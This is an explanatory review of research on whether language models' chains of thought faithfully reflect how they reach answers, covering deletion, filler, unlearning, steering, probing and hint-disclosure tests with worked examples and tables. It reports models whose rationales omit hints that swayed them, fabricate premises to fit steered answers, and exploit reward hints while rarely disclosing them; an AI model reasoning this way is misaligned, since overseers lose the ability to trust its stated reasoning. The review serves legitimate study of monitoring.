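Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran four tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters. In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. Asked what share of all Huhulians have at least four TVs, the model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%.

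- **Cutting short.** The tester keeps only the first part of the chain and makes the model answer from there.
- **Inserting a mistake.** Another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the original model continues the chain. When "24%" became "20%", the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the five options, and chose 4.67%.
- **Paraphrasing.** Another model rewords the first part of the chain without seeing the question. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have contained information that a reader can't see.
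- **Filler.** The tester replaces the whole chain with rows of dots.

Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, and the dots were no better than no chain, although some newer models benefit from filler. Results on the other two tests varied widely by task, and the table shows four of the eight tasks. The scores for these two tests run from 0 to 1 and are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points at which Lanham and colleagues cut or altered the chains.

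| Task | Cutting short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy gain from the chain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

On LogiQA, the chains changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so they must have spoiled about as many answers as they corrected.

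Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes with a simpler measure, how often a model's answer with a chain of thought differed from its answer without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often as the models got larger or the sums got easier. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

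### The accuracy objection

A model that is usually right will usually give the same answer with and without a chain of thought, whether or not it uses the chain. If it gets 95% of questions right in each condition, at least 90% of its answers must match. If matching answers count as evidence against faithfulness, improving a model's direct answers makes its reasoning look less faithful.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. Some weak models also gave matching answers, but only because they favoured one letter, such as "A", regardless of the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the share of matching answers by how often the model chose the same letter when the options were shuffled. The correction raised the share of variation in the scores explained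 by accuracy from 2.5% to 74%.

Part of that correlation is probably built into the correction. With four options, a model that always finds the right answer will choose the same letter after a shuffle only about a quarter of the time, so dividing by that fraction multiplies its score by about four, while the score of a model that always says "A" stays the same. The simpler point about matching answers holds without the correction. Bentham and colleagues also suggest that larger models may already store the information in the steps in their parameters, and so can answer without writing it down.

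Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked a related score against human judgement. The score is the average change in the answer's probability when one step is missing, so faithful chains ought to score higher. People had labelled 633 chains as faithful or unfaithful. In a random pair with one of each, the faithful chain scored higher only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They say a plausible reason is that a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again. The annotators couldn't see inside the models, so their labels may be wrong. But unfaithful chains also tended to score higher in a second set, whose labels came from an experiment with hints.

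### Removing, isolating and shuffling steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, adapted these tests to commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect. They treated each sentence of a rationale as a step. Step necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Step sufficiency is the share of steps that yield the original answer when shown alone. They also shuffled the steps three times to see whether the order matters.

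One of the paper's examples is a film review that reads "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about it, including that "slow" emphasises a flaw, that the tone is critical and that the reviewer is dissatisfied, and answered "negative". Testing this rationale takes 13 probes: five with one step missing, five with one step alone, and three with the steps shuffled. A rationale of n steps takes 2n + 3 probes. Removing any one step left the label unchanged, so necessity was 0%, and each step alone was enough to produce the label, so sufficiency was 100%.

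MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps about the same review, and testing them takes 21 probes. Necessity was 44%, or four of the nine steps. One of the four was the remark that "very, very" amplifies the sentiment. Without it, the model called the review positive.

Their first results covered 10 large models and four tasks: film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). They later extended the study to 16 models and six tasks. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

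| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Arithmetic: necessity | Arithmetic: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| Six small models (average) | 8 | 76 | 55 | 14 |

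Deleting a sentence from GPT-5.4's written reasoning changed its sentiment label about once in a thousand attempts. Deletions also rarely changed Claude Opus's answers, with rates of 3.5% on news topics and under 2% on medical questions. GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of the medical questions with only a letter, which left no steps to test.

For the small models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, necessity varied widely by task. The same procedure measured a necessity of 8% on sentiment and 55% on arithmetic, where the answer depends on intermediate results.

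Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the large models' reasoning is decorative. We would expect low necessity for sentiment and topic labels if the rationales only imitated reasoning, but we would also expect it in several other cases.

### What low necessity can mean

The steps may have been redundant. GPT-5.4's steps about the slow film all support the same label, so even a reader who relied on all of them would keep the label after losing one. The prompt encouraged this overlap by asking for several steps on word choice, tone, context and overall assessment. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that changing a single step rarely mattered, and attributed this to redundancy.

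The model may also have answered from the review itself. All the sentiment probes that Basu and Chakraborty list include the review in the prompt. The sufficiency prompt tells the model to answer "based ONLY on" the single step, but the review appears directly below. A model that can label "very, very slow" without any reasoning will score 100% on sufficiency even if the step is useless. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate on sentiment without written steps as with them.

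A third problem is that rationales often state the answer before they end. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model almost always did this, so they did not paraphrase whole rationales. If the last sentence of a rationale says that the review is negative, the model can still copy that answer when any other sentence is deleted.

Basu and Chakraborty consider redundancy. They argue that if each step alone is enough, the model can't be combining information from several steps, and that shuffling the steps should at least sometimes disturb real reasoning that has several routes to the answer. They accept that this isn't proof and that their estimates of decorative reasoning may be too high. The first argument is weak because the model could see the review. The second doesn't really apply to sentiment, where the steps are mostly separate observations that support the same conclusion in any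 order.

Their follow-up experiment suggests that redundancy explains some of the results. They wrote artificial reviews with either one cue or two conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. With conflicting cues, necessity rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. These models' answers depended more on individual steps when the cues conflicted, which a test using only clear reviews would not have shown.

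Some tasks also make the written steps necessary. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on problems where each operation can't start until the previous one finishes, a transformer's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its chain of thought. Replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on it lowers accuracy to the level the model could reach without a chain.

### What high necessity can mean

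A model can have high necessity because its answers are unstable. MiniMax-M2.5 had a necessity of 76% on AG News, based on 42 examples, but it got only 31% of the labels right. Guessing among the four categories would give 25%. If a model is close to guessing, almost any change to the prompt may change its answer. MiniMax-M2.5's response to the slow film also looks unstable. It answered "positive" when the prompt still included the review and the only remaining step said that the tone conveys frustration.

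Given the review and one of its own steps, o4-mini matched its original sentiment label only 1.6% of the time. There are only two labels, so random guessing would match about half the time. Losing useful reasoning could reduce the model to guessing, but it couldn't make it choose the opposite label almost every time. More likely, many replies contained no label that the scoring program could read, and the program counted them as changed answers. If so, the paper's clearest example of genuine reasoning on sentiment is mostly an artefact of the scoring.

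The same doubt applies to the finding that MiniMax and Kimi-K2.5 need their written steps. When asked for a sentiment label without reasoning, they scored between 0% and 3%. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats to rule out a formatting problem and concluded that the models "genuinely cannot produce correct answers" without steps. But a model that guessed would still score about 50%.

Errors of this kind are easy to make, and the paper reports one. An early version of the AG News program searched each reply for the word "world" before the other categories, so it misread phrases like "real-world implications" as the answer "World". Fixing the error lowered Claude Opus's measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

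*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) may have a similar problem. Mehta compared answers with and without a chain on 100 arithmetic problems. With one chain per problem, the answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. With five chains per problem, Claude's figure rose to 89%. But Mehta scored each chain separately, so writing four more shouldn't affect whether the first one changed the answer. Something other than faithfulness must have changed between the two runs.

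Commercial reasoning models also complicate these tests because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the models' raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. An outsider can delete a sentence from o4-mini's visible explanation but not from the raw chain that came before it, and the model may generate a new hidden chain before it answers each probe.

### Editing a step towards a known answer

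A tester can rule out mere instability by predicting the new answer before making the edit. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* with look-up puzzles about made-up names. The prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model must follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down each name it reaches. If the tester replaces one of those names with another, the remaining facts lead to a different final answer, which the tester knows in advance.

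Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of these edits. A model that was only confused by the edit would rarely give that exact name. The model could have worked out the right answer again, because all the facts were still in the prompt, but it usually followed the altered step. Editing the steps can therefore sometimes reveal that a model depends on them, even when it can still see the question.

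They also made the change inside the network, leaving the written name alone and replacing the model's internal activity at that point with activity from a run in which it had written the other name. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activity at a random position. They consider 76.9% a better estimate than the higher figure from text editing, which they argue overstates how much a model relies on its steps. The two tests differ in what the model can read afterwards, so the gap may have other causes.

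Harder problems don't always make a model depend more on what it writes. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the internal test's success rate fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones.

### Scoring each step in a long chain

Quanta Magazine reported that between 30% and 60% of the "thinking steps" of leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. The figures come from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, who give each step a score from 0 to 1. They slightly change the numbers in a step, make the model answer straight after it, and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The score is

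T = ½ (|a| + |b|)

where a and b are the two movements. The second measurement is there to catch steps that the model can use but doesn't need, such as a check that repeats an earlier calculation. Suppose that altering such a check moves the probability from 0.90 to 0.89 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.39 when they contain errors. Then T is ½ (0.01 + 0.11) = 0.06.

Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if T is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B met this definition, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. In Nemotron's chains, accuracy mostly held when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps but dropped quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones, so the score does identify steps that matter.

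It probably misses some too. The model has to answer immediately after each step, so a step that only helps with later ones may appear to have no effect. Early in a long solution, the final answer may be very unlikely whether or not a number is right, which could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The 30% to 60% figures are better evidence that many steps are dispensable than that the model never used them.

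### Unlearning a step and removing concepts

If a sentence in a rationale says that metals conduct heat, the model can still use that fact after the sentence is deleted. To address this, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, trained the model to assign lower probability to the content words of one step, then had it answer the question again without a rationale. If the answer changed, they concluded that the step described knowledge the model had used.

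They tested four small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset, while inserting a mistake into the text changed it in 16% to 65%. Some of the changes may be side effects, because unlearning a step also altered up to about 5% of the model's answers to other questions. If unlearning one step has a 4% chance of changing the answer by accident, unlearning each step of a five-step rationale separately has an 18% chance of causing at least one accidental change.

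When the answer stays the same, Tutek and colleagues list three possible reasons: the unlearning failed, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the rationale was unfaithful. They therefore treat their figures as a lower limit on faithfulness. The method also tests something slightly different from deletion. Because the model writes no steps in the final test, a changed answer shows that the rationale described something the model relies on, but not that writing it down helped.

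Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for the same kind of agreement inside five open models. They ran each question with and without a chain of thought, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity just before the answer into features, which they treated as concepts. They then removed the concepts that appeared in both runs and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

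The probability usually fell nearly as far as when they removed the same number of the most active concepts, whereas removing random other concepts had almost no effect. The amount of overlap between the runs poorly predicted the size of this drop. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median drop in probability, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the written chain.

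These results need careful interpretation because the comparison only includes questions where both runs led to the same answer. Just before a model writes "B", some of its active concepts may simply represent "B". Removing them would lower the probability of "B" in either run, even if the model had not used the reasoning.

### Running the test on a new task

Editing text is the most practical of these methods because it requires no access to a model's internals. The shop from the earlier example could test whether its message sorter uses its rationales by running five kinds of probe on each of 200 messages.

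1. Show the message and the full rationale again, unchanged. Some answers may differ anyway because of randomness or the new prompt, and this gives a baseline.
2. Show the message without a rationale. If the model gives the same label, deleting single steps is unlikely to reveal much.
3. Delete one step at a time, after taking out any sentence that names the label.
4. Replace the whole rationale with one that argues for the other label.
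5. Show the original rationale without the message, again with the label taken out. This tests whether the steps are enough by themselves, which the sufficiency prompt for sentiment could not do.

Replies that contain no label should go in a separate column, and someone should read a few of the replies the program counted as changes. It also helps to include messages with mixed cues, such as a complaint about both a late parcel and a fee, because the rationale has little effect on the label when a message is clear.

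If 2% of the labels change in the first probe, 3% when a step is missing and 60% when the rationale argues for the other label, then the labels evidently depend on the rationales, and removing one step probably has little effect because the steps are redundant. If only 3% change with the opposite rationale, the labels almost certainly depend on the messages, and the rationales are performative for this task. A rate of 40% for missing steps would suggest strong dependence, unless the unchanged rationale also gave a different label 35% of the time.

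Even if no labels changed in 200 messages, the true rate of label changes could be as high as about 1.5%. The steps within a rationale aren't independent, so 200 messages with five steps each shouldn't count as 1,000 separate tests.

The fourth probe cannot establish whether the model's own rationale affected its answer. If the model follows an argument for "delivery" that someone else wrote, then a rationale can change its answer. But the model might still have chosen "billing" without writing its own rationale for it.

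## Finding when the answer was settled

A rationale can't have produced an answer that was settled before the model began to write it. For example, if the model had already settled on the label "billing" before it wrote about refunds, the argument about refunds didn't decide the label. Timing tests look for the point at which the answer settles, usually by forced answering. This method repeats Lanham and colleagues' cutting-short test at points all along a chain to find when the answer stops changing.

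### One sharp turn

Zhu and colleagues drew this kind of curve for one of their rationales. After each token, they gave the model the question and the rationale so far, had it generate 100 answers, and recorded the share that matched the final answer as that answer's probability. The probability fluctuated before a single jump to the final answer. They had expected it to rise gradually as the rationale broke the task into steps. Some of the fluctuation is probably noise, since a true probability of 50% would often give readings anywhere between 40% and 60%.

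The steps before a sudden jump may still be useful. In the café sum, a model that has only written 42 is probably no more likely to answer 55 than it was at the start, but it needs the 42 to reach that answer. The jump also suggests that this answer was unsettled for much of the rationale.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found the same pattern in newer reasoning models. They forced the model to answer after every sentence and measured its confidence in that answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS-20B, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came 13–23% of the way through the chains from a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% of the way through those from GPT-OSS-20B, so a large part of each chain came after it. They excluded questions the model could answer correctly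 without a chain, so these figures apply only when the model needs to write something before it can answer.

### Reading the answer before the text reveals it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared the answer a model would give early on with what a reader could tell from its text. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly requires recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. All the questions have four options. At each point in a chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

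- with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read the coming answer from the model's internal activity
- with forced answering, which gives a probability for each option
- with a monitor, another language model that read only the text so far and named the option the model seemed to have chosen, or replied "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the chain, while the monitor matched them only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation when the model's answer is already settled. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

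A probe could in principle work out the answer itself. As a check, Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it did no better than guessing. This check is weak, because even a probe capable of solving the questions would do no better than guessing after training on random labels. The agreement with forced answering, which uses no probe, is more reassuring.

To put a number on the difference between tasks, they defined a performativity rate:

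rate = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|

averaged along the chain. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over a chain and the monitor's rises from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, so the rate is 0.40. They also calculated the rate with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
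|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, R1's answer became readable inside the model at about the same pace as it became apparent in the text. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS.

The rate compares slopes, so a low rate doesn't always mean that the text revealed the answer as soon as the model settled on it. If a model settled on its answer at the start and the text never indicated it, both lines would be flat and the rate would be zero. The monitor's instructions also inflate the gap. The monitor had to treat a discussion of the options as neutral and reply "N/A" when in doubt, so it detected the answer late whenever a model reviewed all the options before choosing one, even if the review was useful.

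Larger models seemed to settle earlier. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained on R1's output. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain, while a probe could read the answer almost at once in the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The larger model probably knows more of the answers already. But the three models in between, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results, and some of the probes for the smaller models trained poorly, so the trend may be partly due to the probes.

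If the answer is already settled, the model should also be able to stop early. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. When they stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy, so the text it skipped had little effect on accuracy.

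### Second thoughts in the text

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait" or "I see now", which could be for show. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark every step where R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of the 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in its answer was at least 90% throughout. About 1 step in 50 in these responses was one of these turning points, compared with 1 in 22 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference.

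Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points reflect real uncertainty, and their summary says these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief. That wording is too strong for a twofold difference in rate. The model also did not change its mind in every response outside the confident group. Those responses may have involved harder questions, which could prompt more hedging whether or not the hedging has any effect. When the researchers looked for shifts in the probe's reading within ten steps of a turning point, they found no consistent pattern across models and datasets.

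Individual cases can be more convincing. In one, R1 had to say what `print tuple[0]` would output in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which would be right in Python 2, rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's reading moved to another answer. So an answer can still change after a probe reads it with 90% confidence.

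### When the text and the internal answer disagree

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made a similar comparison at every step, using nine open models and seven benchmarks. They estimated the model's internal probability of the correct answer with the logit lens, a method that converts activity from the model's layers directly into probabilities for the next token. They then checked whether this probability was above 30% and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two results agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

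On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, the correct answer tended to appear in the text before its internal probability passed 30%, so a disagreement between the two doesn't always mean that the model settled on the answer before writing it. This could happen when a model mentions the right option while listing all of them. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one looks undecided.

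Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0%, was "confabulated steps", where the text continues after the answer has stabilised. They counted a mismatched step as confabulated if the probability of the correct answer changed by less than two percentage points. But that probability can also stay flat near zero before the model has settled on any answer. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses that didn't meet the paper's own test for early commitment, which requires the internal answer to settle at least two steps before it appears in the text. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models keep writing after settling on an answer.

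They also tested whether the content of these steps mattered. In 1,733 responses, they replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from a different response, left the rest of the chain alone, and had the model answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step or a random one instead lowered it by about 2 points.

This is better evidence than the flat probabilities, because it shows that the model usually didn't need the meaning of that step. The difference from other steps is small, though, and the effects on some tasks were much larger than the average. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up creatures, and rose by 9.7 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The test also replaced only one step at a time, so it can't rule out that several of these steps together served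 as a check.

Li and colleagues argue that the confabulated steps were not checks, because in a sample of 314 responses the model's answer never changed during one. That argument is close to circular, because a step that overturned the answer would have moved the answer's probability by more than two points and so would not have counted as confabulated.

### Changing an answer before the rationale begins

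This evidence would be stronger if changing the early answer also changed the final one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests this with five small chat models on four yes-or-no tasks. The models had to judge, for example, whether a sentence about a soldier talking into an iPhone at Iwo Jima contained an anachronism, or whether a statement about sport was plausible.

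First they read the model's activity at the last token before the chain of thought, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged this activity over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = average for "yes" − average for "no"

The result, w, is a direction in the model's internal activity. The closer a new question's activity lies to this direction, the more likely a "yes" answer is. These predictions had an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

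But a probe can succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies the answer. In the anachronism task, it might detect that the sentence mentions a modern gadget, even if the model doesn't use that fact to choose its answer. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of w to the model's activity, x, as it writes:

x′ = x + αw

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push is towards "yes" or "no". If the answer follows the push, the direction affects the answer rather than only correlating with it. Any strong interference can confuse a model, so Cox and colleagues also pushed just as hard in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task.

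The rationales sometimes changed to suit the new answer. One model correctly called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi and a free throw implausible, but when steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, as the question had said, and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Many rationales had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. In a random sample of 200 that Cox and colleagues used to check their automated judge, the judge had classed 108 this way.

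Steering is stronger evidence than decoding because it intervenes on the model, but this experiment doesn't prove that the early answer caused the final one. Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token, including the answer itself, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the final answer directly. Stopping the steering before the model states its answer would help rule this out.

The result may not extend to reasoning models either. For GPT-OSS-20B, the answer was much harder to read in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain itself.

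### A first guess or a settled answer

Even a perfect probe can't show how easily a model's answer would change. Cox and colleagues provide a good test of this, because they also replaced correct rationales with either three dots or a misleading version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | AUC before the chain | Accuracy gain from the chain (points) | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading rationale |
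|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 | 7% | 68% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.91 | +9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | +9.7 | 6% | 32% |

The answer was equally readable in advance for anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, but a misleading rationale overturned it nearly four times as often for anachronisms. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning a contrary argument can still overturn them. For sports, the early reading was good, but the chain of thought still raised accuracy by 9 points, so the final answer was not always the one the model would have given at the start.

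Scalena and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B often held one or more wrong or different answers with high confidence before reaching its final one. These reasoning chains were more than twice as long as the others. Stopping at the first confident answer would have prevented the model from revising it.

Text after the commitment boundary had less influence on the answer, but still some. In chains for the AIME competition, altering 20% of the numbers after the boundary, by up to 5 in either direction, left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs. Altering 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removing the rest of the chain left it unchanged in 61%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 72% and 27%. The comparison is uneven because the model could still read the intact first part of the chain when the later numbers were altered, which helped preserve the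 answer. Even so, altering half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model was not ignoring that text.

Some definitions don't allow for later steps that check the answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment point at the first step where forced answering gives the correct answer, and counts every step after it as performative. The paper says this measures only timing, not whether the steps caused the answer. With only two labels, even the measured timing can be wrong, because an early guess is often right.

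### Telling a check from a performance

A pupil who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it, because the second addition would probably have exposed a mistake. An answer can stay the same whether the later reasoning is a check or only for show, so a test that tells them apart has to include cases where the early answer is wrong.

*First Try Matters* (2025) measured how much reasoning models gain by continuing after their first candidate answer to a mathematics problem. The text after that answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and improved accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%, so some of it did correct mistakes. But the models reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were checking where mistakes were most likely.

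The shop could look for the same thing in its message sorter. Suppose the model gives the right label for 180 of 200 messages when forced to answer before the rationale. If the full rationales then correct 12 of the 20 wrong labels and make 1 right label wrong, they are improving the answers, even though the other 187 labels stay the same. If they correct 2 labels and make 2 wrong, there is no sign that they act as a useful check. Replacing the rationales with filler would show whether their content made the difference.

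A tester can also plant the mistake, for example by starting the chain with "This looks like a delivery problem" on messages that are clearly about billing, and then let the model continue. A model that is checking its reasoning should usually notice the error and say so, and its internal answer should change at that point, as R1's did in the Python example. If the model writes a paragraph of apparent doubt and still answers "delivery", it was probably only imitating doubt. If it answers "billing" without questioning the first line, it may have ignored the chain and gone back to the message.

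## Checking whether the rationale names what moved the answer

A rationale can affect the answer and still omit what led the model to write it. In the shop example, the clerk's note decided the label, but the model's rationale was about refunds. Testers can look for such omissions by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the rationale mentions it.

### Planting a cue

The tester asks each question twice, once as it stands and once with a cue that points to a particular answer. A case counts as influenced if the model's answer changes to the one the cue suggests. The result is a disclosure rate:

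disclosure rate = influenced cases whose rationale mentions the cue / all influenced cases

Suppose the shop runs its sorter on 200 messages, then runs it again with a clerk's note on each message suggesting the other label. The label switches on 46 messages, and 12 of those 46 rationales mention the note, so the disclosure rate is 26%. The other 154 messages don't count, because a rationale need not mention a note that had no effect.

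The shop should also run the messages a second time without the notes. If 6 labels change anyway, about 6 of the 46 switches were probably due to chance, and the true rate could be nearer 12 in 40, or 30%. Chance matters most when there are only two labels, because every change is then to the suggested label. With four labels, a random change would match the suggestion only about a third of the time.

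Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that they used hard reasoning tasks and cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the rationales never mentioned them.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the test to reasoning models. It added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had already given that answer, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, code showing what an automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained without authorization. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint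 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Rationales that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned the hints in their rationales less than 2% of the time. This is unsurprising if the reward depends only on the final answer, since a model gains nothing by disclosing the hint.

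### What counts as a mention

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with similar but more explicit hints, and measured disclosure in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched the chains for phrases such as "the professor believes", and three other models judged the chains without any.

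| Hint | Influenced cases | Disclosure, Sonnet | Disclosure, phrase search and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion had the highest disclosure rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. At least 43% of those chains passed the phrase search or its judges but not Sonnet's test. This is probably because a model often writes that the professor favours B and that it will work the problem out itself, then finds reasons for B. Such a rationale mentions the hint but suggests that it had no influence.

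By Sonnet's count, disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's paper. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates shouldn't be compared across studies.

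The result also depends on whether the tester checks the thinking or the final response. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a short final response leaves out most of the thinking anyway. In either case, someone who reads only the final response will usually not learn about the hint.

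### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

A professor's opinion is an artificial influence, and models might mention ordinary influences more often. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for hidden influences without adding any to the prompt. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, must have answered one of them incorrectly.

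The researchers used 7,400 pairs of questions and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

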